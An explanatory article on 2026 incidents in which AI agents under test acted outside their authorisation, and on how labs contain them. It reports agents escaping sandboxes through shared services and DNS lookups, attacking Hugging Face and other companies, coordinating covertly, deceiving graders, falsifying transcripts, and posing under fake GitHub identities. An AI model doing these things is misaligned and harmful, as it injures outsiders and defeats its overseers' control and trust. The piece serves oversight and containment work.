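# Unsanctioned AI agent behaviour in internal testing and training: how labs contain, investigate and disclose it, and who is responsible

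## Agents, sandboxes and the people who answer for them

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is an AI model that works through many steps on its own, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Its behaviour is unsanctioned when it does something the people running it have not authorised. The problem drew wide attention in July and August 2026. Within about two weeks, the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real organisations or people on the internet.

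Most documented cases come from inside the organisations that build or test models. Of the 22 incidents audited in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), only one came from a deployed product. Twelve came from evaluations, six from internal tests, and three from training or evaluation environments that interacted with public services. These counts depend on who searches their records and publishes the results, so they don't show how often such incidents occur.

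### How an agent works and learns

An agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A simple chatbot stops after returning an answer, but an agent runs in a loop in which the model writes out some reasoning (its chain of thought), issues a command to a tool, receives the output and continues from there, with no person in between. The record of reasoning, commands and outputs is called the transcript. In the incidents Anthropic examined in an assessment of its own models, each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

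One model can run many agents at once, each with its own task. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July 2026 experiments, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside inquiry by researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and the research group Redwood Research.

Developers build such models in two broad stages. Pretraining on text supplies general knowledge. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to complete tasks. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (often another program) scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the steps behind high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can reward only what it checks, which is often just the result. In its technical report on the July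 incident, OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour. Researchers call exploiting the grader in this way reward hacking.

### Tests, sandboxes and missing safeguards

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Labs evaluate a model's hacking ability before release to learn what protections it will need. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains the common format, the capture-the-flag task. The agent receives a fictional scenario and is told to break into another machine on the network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The task does not specify how. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that resemble real ones. ExploitGym,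 which OpenAI was running in July, consists of 898 tasks based on real software flaws. The agent has to turn a reported flaw into a working attack.

These tests must be realistic to be informative, but Anthropic points out that a realistic-looking target is therefore no clear sign to a model that it has left the simulation, because exercises commonly include such details. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) argues that, unless something enforces the limits of the exercise, the difference between a simulated target and a real one may have no practical meaning for an agent with an open-ended goal, working tools and a way to search.

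A sandbox is the isolated computing environment that enforces those limits. It confines the agent's commands to a container or virtual machine, a walled-off portion of a computer, and controls which network connections leave that space. At OpenAI, each run had its own container, while network rules varied with the work. Some runs had no internet access, some could install software packages through an internal store, and some could read web content through a controlled cache. OpenAI also intended the sandboxes to isolate agents from one another, but the shared package store undermined that isolation.

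An agent described as sandboxed may still have internet access. AISI confined its agents' machines but deliberately left the internet open, so it could accurately state that no agent had escaped its sandbox, although agents had reached outsiders. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that the lack of any network sandboxing was the most surprising part of AISI's account.

Hacking tests also usually omit the safeguards that surround a released model, including classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous activity), standing instructions and automated monitors. Labs leave these out because, if a filter blocks the attack, they learn little about what the model could do for someone who got past it. OpenAI (2026) ran ExploitGym without its production classifiers to estimate the upper limit of its models' abilities. AISI can switch off developers' classifiers because the developers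 treat it as a trusted testing partner.

The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents kept their safety training even with the filters removed, and the company distinguishes them from the "helpful-only" versions it sometimes uses in tests. Without filters, however, safety depends much more on containment, and Anthropic accepts that removing them is safe only inside a properly contained test. OpenAI later found that the production instructions and surrounding software it had gone without can cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI designed that evaluation after the incident, so the figure is better evidence that the safeguards matter than of the size of their effect.

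### Three routes to unsanctioned behaviour

An agent's behaviour is unsanctioned if it was not authorised, even if the agent broke no barrier and had no bad motive. The *Competing-Hazards* audit includes a case from Anthropic's Claude 4 documentation in which an agent contacted regulators and the media on its own initiative. The audit counts this as an effect outside the sanctioned scope because the operator had not approved it.

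An agent can get outside its authorisation in three ways:

- It breaks a barrier. OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw in the package store to reach the internet, and went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.
- It walks through a barrier that someone left open by mistake. Anthropic told Claude models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection live, and the models broke into real organisations' systems.
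- It has permitted access but exceeds its task. AISI gave agents the internet so that they could download tools, and one of them tried to slip malicious code into a public software project.

Other papers divide the cases differently. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) separates agents that found a way out from agents whose misconfigured environment gave them one, and puts a reported Google Gemini case in the second group. AISI's case fits neither group well, since its network worked as planned. *AI Safety* (2026) sorts by type of failure, so a single incident can appear under several headings. This has some merit, because real incidents mix the three routes, which therefore describe individual actions better than whole incidents. In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents were already leaving one another notes in the package store. This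 broke no barrier, because they used login details that OpenAI had given them for installing software. Other agents at OpenAI were allowed web access and used it to try out strangers' exposed credentials.

Distinguishing between the routes is useful mainly because each needs a different fix. If an agent breaks through a barrier, the lab needs stronger barriers and more of them. If the barrier was already open, the lab needs checks before the test begins. If the agent exceeds its task, the lab needs to set clear limits and monitor the agent while it works.

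They are a poorer guide to how badly the model behaved. In July, Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their conformity with what their makers intend. It reasoned that the connection had been left open by mistake and that the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. It withdrew much of that argument in a later assessment, after finding a fourth incident, also in a test by the same outside partner. It concluded that the models had read the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. When researchers reran parts of one transcript with stronger signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

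A harder problem is that the people in charge often don't state the limits. None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents specified which systems were in scope. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with safety training. One can fairly object that an agent cannot exceed a limit that nobody set. This objection has some force when the agent had reason to think a target was part of the exercise, but much less when the agent's own reasoning acknowledged the limit. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents at OpenAI joined the attack on Hugging Face while recognising that it was out of scope.

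### What falls outside the term

Human misuse differs from unsanctioned agent behaviour because a person intends the harm and uses the AI system to cause it. The security company Irregular similarly distinguishes an agent hijacked by an outside attacker from an agent that is itself the threat. Hacking tests are harder to classify because the people running them do order an attack. But they order it against a fictional target, and the agent's behaviour becomes unsanctioned when it targets a real one.

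Escaping a sandbox is also different from stealing model weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model outside its developer's control. An agent that escapes a sandbox has not normally copied them, because the model runs outside the sandbox, on a different computer from the one the agent operates. Anthropic reported that none of the models in its first three incidents copied itself out.

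When a fault appears in a released product, customers are using it, usually with production safeguards switched on, and the developer has already decided that the model is fit for release. By contrast, AISI stressed that the configurations it tested were not commercially available, and the model behind most of OpenAI's incident was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

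### The Mythos Preview case

An episode that Anthropic disclosed on 7 April 2026 shows that the definition sometimes depends on fine distinctions. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's test results, describes an exercise in which an earlier version of the model had control of a secured sandbox computer. A simulated user instructed the model to try to escape and to find a way to send a message to the researcher in charge.

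The model succeeded in gaining broad internet access from a system meant to reach only a few predetermined services. It notified the researcher, who was in a park when the unexpected email arrived. It then posted details of its method on several websites that were hard to find but technically public. Anthropic called the posts "concerning and unasked-for".

The escape and the email were sanctioned, since the test instructions called for both, but the publication was not. It is less clear whether the broad internet access was sanctioned. Anthropic lists it among the model's "additional, more concerning actions", yet an instruction to contact someone outside seems to permit some outside connection, and the instruction as Anthropic reports it set no limit on how much. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms from AI, made the same distinction between sanctioned and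 unsanctioned actions. Its *Incident 1613* (2026) covers only the posting and expressly excludes the escape and the email.

The model had permission to break through the barrier, but what it did with its access afterwards was unsanctioned, so the case belongs with agents that exceed their task. The escape was also limited. The model's weights were held on machines separate from the sandbox computer, and the model showed no ability to reach those machines or Anthropic's other internal systems.

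The same document records less dramatic cases from inside Anthropic. A researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results, and it shut down every similar evaluation that other users were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another time, the model posted internal code publicly, against its user's intent. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions. It was fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unwanted means and was not pursuing a hidden goal. It also conceded that it had not known how much risk these versions posed when it first used them internally.

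### The parties

Five kinds of parties have duties or claims when an agent under test reaches the outside world. The lab trains the model, controls its weights and decides which safeguards to remove. It often also runs the test, so it holds the transcripts that others could use to learn what happened.

An outside company or research group may build the test, and its role can be large or small. Irregular supplied the environments in which Anthropic's first three incidents occurred. A misunderstanding between the two companies left the internet connection open without either knowing. ExploitGym came from researchers at four institutions, including the University of California, Berkeley, and the Max Planck Institute. Willison (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that their published design restricted outside connections to a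 short list. OpenAI ran the tasks on its own infrastructure and was responsible for securing the network boundary. The researchers were still responsible for the tasks, some of which were impossible to solve as intended.

A government evaluator such as AISI tests models that other organisations made. In the AISI incident, Anthropic and OpenAI had trained the models, while AISI chose to connect them to the open internet and switched off the classifiers.

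Makers of supporting software are also involved because every sandbox depends on ordinary programs. JFrog develops Artifactory, the package store at OpenAI. Only JFrog could fix Artifactory's flaws for all users, but OpenAI hosted its own copy and decided which agents could reach it.

With duties spread so widely, *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* calls for labs and vendors to agree in advance who will pause a test, notify others and preserve evidence. After its incidents, Anthropic said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible way to get faults fixed, but it does not determine how a court or regulator would divide the blame.

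The affected party is the person or organisation outside the test whose systems or data the agent touched. Affected parties in 2026 included Hugging Face, the companies that Claude models broke into, the code-hosting platform GitHub and a volunteer who maintained a project there. They had not agreed to take part in a test. When Anthropic contacted the organisations from its first three incidents, neither of the two it reached had noticed the intrusion.

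## What the agents did in the known incidents

Nearly all the known incidents took place in tests of hacking ability between January and July 2026. One earlier case occurred during ordinary training, with no hacking exercise to prompt the agent to look for a way out. Researchers affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba were using reinforcement learning to train an agent called ROME. *Let It Flow* (2025), their technical report on the model, describes how the agent opened a connection from a training server to a computer outside their network and used processors reserved for training to mine cryptocurrency. Its tasks called for neither. The developers bore the harm themselves, in lost computing power and higher costs. Their account is short, so the case is weaker evidence about scale or causes than the 2026 incidents.

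### Four labs and one testing partner

The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, and one of OpenAI's, happened in capture-the-flag tasks that Irregular supplied, with internet access left open by mistake. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular regards the four labs' cases as a single issue. The models' actions once they were online varied a good deal.

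Anthropic has identified four incidents, made up of seven runs. In the earliest, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it found it could not abort its task. Anthropic discovered this incident last and has studied it less closely than the others, but its preliminary view is that it was no more severe.

None of the other three began before April. In one exercise, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one on the internet and attacked it with basic methods. According to Anthropic's July account, the model took login credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of data from the company's live operations. In its later assessment, Anthropic added that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records,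 so the harm was greater than the July account suggested. In every run the model eventually recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Twice it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 caused harm less directly. A document in its exercise told employees of a made-up company to install a software package that did not exist. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wait for the company to install it. Early on, it noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it convinced itself that the registry was simulated.

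The model then had to open a PyPI account, which required an email address, and the email providers it tried asked for a phone number. It spent hundreds of actions on these obstacles. It tried credentials for payment services and searched for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, and when that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. It published the package about 1,400 actions into a run of 1,881.

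The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. If so, the package did less damage than it would have on 15 ordinary systems, since these were meant to run suspicious code. But one company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. The model was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out.

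The remaining Anthropic incident involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. The run took place in or around June, judging by the date in the model's reasoning. The model was working on its task as intended when its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the missing target, it reached the public internet, tested whether the network was real and concluded that it was a sealed replica. The model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into neighbouring systems and their cloud accounts, downloaded files and installed a script for controlling a machine remotely. More than 450 actions after the first break-in, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

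On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had exploited a real website during an Irregular exercise. The fictional target again shared its name with a real domain. The model found credentials for the site and used them to operate it. Irregular was still investigating but had found no effect beyond the site's own data. The resemblance to the Opus 4.7 incident suggests that both labs ran the same exercise, and their models may have attacked the same site. Neither lab has confirmed this, but the possible overlap is a reason not to add the labs' victim counts together.

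Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model exploited a security flaw to enter the systems of a company that Meta has not named. Meta confirmed the break-in on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports a more serious claim, from one anonymous source familiar with the matter, that the model also changed the company's internal systems. An Irregular spokesperson denied that the incident had involved any "sophisticated cyber action", according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026).

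Google's Gemini broke into three companies, as Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. The break-ins happened in May, but Google confirmed them only in September. According to a news report quoted by Willison, in one case Gemini guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it found credentials in a public code repository. Google said that the model stopped each intrusion after determining that it had reached a real company. That would be better behaviour than Opus 4.7 showed in the same partner's tests, but the account is Google's own, and three cases are too few to rank the models.

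### OpenAI's package store, April to early July

OpenAI's largest incident developed over about three months, mostly through the package store, Artifactory. The earliest file OpenAI knows an agent wrote there in 2026 dates from 20 April. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online documents the agent could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the store and failed, but it left a file behind.

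Four days later, another agent needed a protein data file that it could not access. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own.

On 26 May, agents used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. The same day, agents that already had web access found the publicly exposed credentials of six Hugging Face users. They used these without permission to create a repository on the platform and run a small relay program there. This was more than six weeks before the break-in, and OpenAI has found no evidence that the two are connected.

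On 26 June, during an ExploitGym run, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator control of the store, and created administrator accounts for themselves. Over the following week they ran their own commands on the server and used the notes to exchange commands, results and credentials. Late on 4 July, the volume of their activity brought the server down. OpenAI replaced it with a clean copy, which erased the old messages, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

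### The attack on Hugging Face, 8–13 July

An agent reached the public internet again just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), only about three hours after the start of the earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined. The model behind most of the activity had been in training while the earlier notes and the internet access existed, which may help explain why its agents found both again so fast.

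By late afternoon, agents were leaving one another messages. That night an agent later known as PHASEONE10841 started what became the main message board. It had concluded that its task was impossible and asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

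The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it. They wrongly expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, so many of them tried to deceive it. An agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget took over its notes and began assigning work to other agents, which often divided it up and passed it on. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to this coordinator.

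Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help other agents. Agents falsified commands or results in at least 96 transcripts. The falsifications that investigators found were all small, obvious tests of a method for disguising what an agent had done, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

The agents' search for clues about the scorer led to the attack on Hugging Face. On 9 July, agents broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base for later steps. Modal confirmed that its platform had stayed secure. Agents also used exposed credentials to enter a user's account at a storage service that OpenAI does not name, and kept stolen credentials and attack tools there over the next few days. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users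 in a public dataset and posted them to the board.

Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset designed to make a Hugging Face server disclose internal files. The server disclosed files that included credentials for live systems. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. Shortly after 16:00, another agent ran its own commands on a production worker, one of the servers that process data for Hugging Face's users. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined the attack, and about 700 took part in all. In under 13 hours, they went from a single worker to administrator-level access in several of the company's server clusters.

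Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. The others carried on, downloading a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account and collecting credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services, messaging platform and private network. Early on 13 July, they copied Hugging Face's source code. They also altered one private code repository and proposed a change to it, which never reached the live product. Hugging Face shut them out that day.

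According to OpenAI, whose models carried out the attack, the agents ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read rows from private datasets and placed some of the private data they had taken in public repositories on the platform, although they encrypted at least one archive first. Wijk and colleagues independently counted agents and messages, but their remit did not include checking OpenAI's account of the damage.

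The agents seem to have gained little for their own purposes. The coordinator sent agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the machines that served the test's targets. They found none, and the coordinator stopped pursuing the idea.

Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal-only research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI attributes the main chain of break-ins to the same model.

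GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, accounted for the other 5%. One of its agents repeated the method for running code on a Hugging Face worker and obtained some credentials and limited information, but the platform blocked its attempts to go further. Another copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one, and another read ten protected rows from a model evaluation dataset. The model was running with reduced safeguards, so these actions are weak evidence of how the version customers use would behave.

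### OpenAI's own systems

Agents also attacked OpenAI itself. OpenAI treats these attacks separately because they did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in. From 9 July, agents tried to make the package store distribute a doctored program under the name of a trusted one, so that an agent's assigned target would run it. They planted the doctored program, but OpenAI found no sign that any machine had run it. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the rebuilt store used to approve administrator credentials. They could then make such credentials for themselves.

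The most serious activity came on 19 July. Agents used a publicly known flaw to take full control of a machine that the package store ran on, then moved from there into connected systems. In a separate run, agents built on a different internal-only model found key material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. This model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model, but its later training was different. It was neither the research model behind the Hugging Face attack nor GPT-5.6 Sol.

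That day, agents gained administrator control of a server cluster and read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, stored in a cloud service. They also created network entry points that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's research infrastructure to the internet. At 17:34 they captured a flag by solving the challenge itself. OpenAI's staff began stopping the runs three minutes later.

OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or its products. The damage was to its research systems, parts of which it had to rebuild.

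### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI's incident began less than a week later. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs of seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The comparison between the models is rough, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, and later agents picked up what it had left behind.

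According to OpenAI, the agents' prompt identified the simulated networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, but it did not cover how the agents could use the open internet.

In the most serious episode, the Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and created several fake identities on GitHub. It then submitted the malicious code hidden in what looked like an ordinary bug fix. A second account posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the change, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The agent also contacted the developers through a file-transfer service, and some of its messages carried harmful code. Elsewhere, it planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants.

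When a GitHub user publicly identified the code as malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing. It replaced the hidden code with a new variant and claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake. It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the change.

The agent got its code to run once. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, which draws on AISI's technical report, describes how another GitHub user tested the suspicious code in an isolated container. The agent briefly had full control inside the container and looked for GitHub credentials but recovered nothing. AISI found no evidence that it reached anything beyond the container.

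Agents from different runs also helped one another, although AISI had given them no shared channel. One left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public view. It also registered accounts with outside service providers. Its other unsanctioned action was to make a server carrying attack code reachable from the internet, but the setup did not work.

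AISI found that the incidents caused no real-world harm. That is fair if harm means stolen data or compromised systems, but it leaves out the deception itself and the time volunteers spent dealing with a false contributor. AISI also acknowledged that several cases came close to causing harm, and that preventing it depended on people being alert.

### The incidents compared

Technical sophistication did not reliably predict harm. Opus 4.7 used basic methods and deleted a real company's records, while the elaborate deception in AISI's test obtained nothing. In the table, "confirmed harm" means harm that the developer or evaluator has acknowledged. The safeguards entry for Meta relies on a letter in which the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questions how Meta authorises reduced guardrails in its evaluations.

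| Incident | Route out | Model | Safeguards | Systems touched | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, reported 2025 | Outside connection that the agent opened from a training server | ROME | Unclear | Developers' training servers; an outside computer | Loss of computing power to cryptocurrency mining |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Internet left open by mistake | Early version of Opus 4.6 | Production safeguards off | Third parties' systems | Unauthorised access |
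| Anthropic, April 2026 or later | Internet left open by mistake | Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Production safeguards off | One company's live systems | Theft of credentials and user data; deletion of records |
| Anthropic, April 2026 or later | Internet left open by mistake | Mythos 5 | Production safeguards off | PyPI; 15 systems that ran the package; one security company's database | Malicious code on 15 systems; theft of credentials; database access |
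| Anthropic, around June 2026 | Internet left open by mistake | Internal research model | Production safeguards off | Neighbouring systems and cloud accounts | Unauthorised access; file downloads |
| Google, May 2026 | Internet left open by mistake | Gemini | Unclear | Three companies | Unauthorised access |
| OpenAI at Irregular, disclosed August 2026 | Internet left open by mistake | OpenAI model, not named | Reduced | One real website | Unauthorised access and use of the site's credentials |
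| Meta, disclosed August 2026 | Internet left open by mistake | Muse Spark 1.1 | Apparently reduced | One company | Unauthorised access; reported changes to internal systems not confirmed |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 8–13 July 2026 | Flaws in the package store | Internal-only research model (about 95% of agents); GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) | Classifiers off, other safeguards reduced | Hugging Face; a Modal customer's application; a user's account at a storage service | Agents' code on 41 production workers; theft of four private repositories, credentials and private data |
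| OpenAI's own systems, 9–19 July 2026 | Flaws in the package store and the machine beneath it | Internal-only research model; on 19 July also a different internal-only model | Classifiers off, other safeguards reduced | Package store, server cluster, stored secrets | Compromise of research systems; no effect found on customer data |
| AISI, 25–28 July 2026 | Internet access that AISI had allowed | Mythos 5 (17 actions); GPT-5.6 Sol (2 actions) | Developers' classifiers off | GitHub; an open-source project and its maintainers; a bystander's isolated container; other online services | None found by AISI; breaches of GitHub's terms of service |

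## Setting up a test so that the agent stays inside it

Testers can prevent many of these incidents before the agent starts. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's hacking tests had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when they needed several. Anthropic now follows a set of practices in its own tests and asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to them. The practices don't apply to customers who use its released models with the safeguards on.

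Such practices are still voluntary. OpenAI promised in August to review how it agrees scope, isolation and credential handling with outside testers. AISI wants to work with the labs on shared practices that could later inform formal standards, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI is not seeking to impose requirements.

### Deciding whether the test needs the internet

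Labs give a model internet access during tests, and remove its safeguards, to measure its full ability. If a test is too restrictive, a lab may underestimate the model and protect it too weakly. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* makes this argument and says that controlled internet access is sometimes critical because real attackers rely on the internet. The exercise with the clashing company name, for example, tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's live database. The model had to research the company, find and use private keys, extract data and try to avoid detection.

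The first reason to contain a test is that it can put outsiders at risk without their agreement. Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, reported that security experts think the most capable models may need a fully isolated test environment, since OpenAI's agents got past standard network restrictions. Open network access can also distort the results. OpenAI's agents searched online for solutions that ExploitGym required them to work out themselves, and a flag obtained that way is poor evidence of the skill under test.

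Realism is a good reason to give an agent internet access when the test measures how well it researches a target or finds tools online, but a weak one when the agent only has to turn a reported flaw into a working attack. AISI gave agents internet access mainly so that they could download tools, which doesn't require letting them create accounts and write to strangers.

A tester could try to limit agents to reading and downloading, but this can be hard to enforce. In May, for example, OpenAI's agents created a repository on Hugging Face through OpenAI's controlled web cache.

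AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It already had fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except its cyber ranges. It had accepted the risk there with earlier, less capable models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the tighter controls were in place and most evaluations could resume.

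By default, Anthropic allows no internet access except a connection to the model's own API, through which software sends requests to the model. A complete air gap would cut that connection too, and the agent can't work without it when the model runs on a different computer from the sandbox. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic works with the tester to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

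### Isolating the machine and its network

Isolating the test machine keeps an agent's commands from affecting the host computer. A container provides fairly weak isolation because it shares the core of the operating system with the host, and a flaw in that core can let the agent out. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so an agent normally has to break through another layer of software to reach the host.

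Neither kind of sandbox limits where the agent's network traffic can go, so the network needs separate controls. AISI ran its agents in virtual machines, and none tried to break out, but they still reached strangers through the open connection.

Events at OpenAI on 9 July show why the virtual machine around a test sandbox and the network controls should not depend on each other. An agent gained full control of its virtual machine, and a second agent did the same that night. When the second agent then tried to reach the internet, OpenAI's network controls still blocked it, but it got round them through the package store, Artifactory.

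OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in virtual-machine sandboxes, with one layer of network isolation at the sandbox and an independent one in the wider cluster of computers. It bars high-risk work from reaching the internet directly or through another system, although some tasks may use a cached internet service. Further controls should prevent agents from altering their own network boundary, as agents did on 19 July by creating new entry points. Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, reported in August that work on Astra would stay paused until OpenAI had moved it to the new standard.

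A second layer of containment helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past each of two layers. If the failures are independent, its chance of getting past both is 1 in 10,000. But the second layer adds almost no protection if one stolen administrator password opens both.

Testers also have to consider every kind of traffic. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns that blocking outbound internet access does not close every way out. Earlier in 2026, the security company Check Point found that ChatGPT's sandbox for running code blocked ordinary web traffic but allowed the lookups that translate website names into addresses. Check Point showed that these lookups could carry data out and commands in. OpenAI fixed the problem in February, and there was no evidence that anyone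 had abused it.

Strong isolation inside a lab does not contain agents in tests that run elsewhere. In April, before its July disclosures, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort that included blocking all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. It later acknowledged that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

### Removing shared services and credentials

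On 21 July, OpenAI described its test environment as "highly isolated", with network access limited to installing packages through an internal service, the package store. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, called this bad design and a classic failure of isolation, because the agents were separated from one another but shared a component with network access. The criticism is largely fair, although OpenAI had introduced the store partly to keep containers from contacting public software registries directly.

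Many of OpenAI's research workloads also shared one login for the store, and in late June agents used that login to gain administrator access. After the store went down in July, OpenAI stopped giving the shared login to new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests agents could make. Agents still reached the internet through the store soon after hacking tests resumed.

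On 20 July, OpenAI blocked agents' access to the store, and it later removed the store from that research environment. Removing it also dealt with the flaws that OpenAI didn't know about, which the earlier repairs had not covered.

Agents often need extra software, so a tester can't always remove the service that supplies it without replacing it. If the tester knows which packages a task requires, they can copy them into the sandbox before the run. Otherwise the service is part of the boundary and needs the same protection as the sandbox. OpenAI now plans to isolate, restrict or replace every supporting service that high-risk work can still reach.

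Anthropic requires its partners to keep API keys outside the test environment, so that the agent can't read them and use them to make its own requests. The SANS Internet Storm Center advises that sandboxes have no path to credentials for live systems.

### Checking the seal before each run

Anthropic and Irregular both believed their test environment was sealed. Anthropic later concluded that carefully checking every path to the internet before the tests began would have helped expose the mistake. It now requires testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

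One check is not enough, because both the test environment and the world outside it change. Irregular normally checks that an invented company's name doesn't match a real company or website. Because the real domain was obscure, it missed the clash in the exercise that Opus 4.7 attacked. A name can also be free when a tester designs an exercise and taken a month later, so Irregular now plans to recheck names before each run. It also wants a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up and agreeing it with the lab. Time is an obstacle, since Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations.

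The simplest check is to try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox. This would have revealed the open connection at Irregular. OpenAI's environment would probably have passed, because direct connections failed there and the way out was an unknown flaw in a permitted service.

Anthropic therefore also asks testers to use the model itself to look for weaknesses. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration without running anything. Testers then tell it to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. Humans supervise closely, and the trial runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

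A few trials without a failure are weak evidence when failures are rare. Irregular found incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If each run has an independent probability *p* of failure, the chance that *n* runs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, a tester who makes 100 runs has a 99% chance of seeing no failure, and would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Telling the model to escape should make failures more frequent and easier to find. Even so, Anthropic recommends testing at length, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs.

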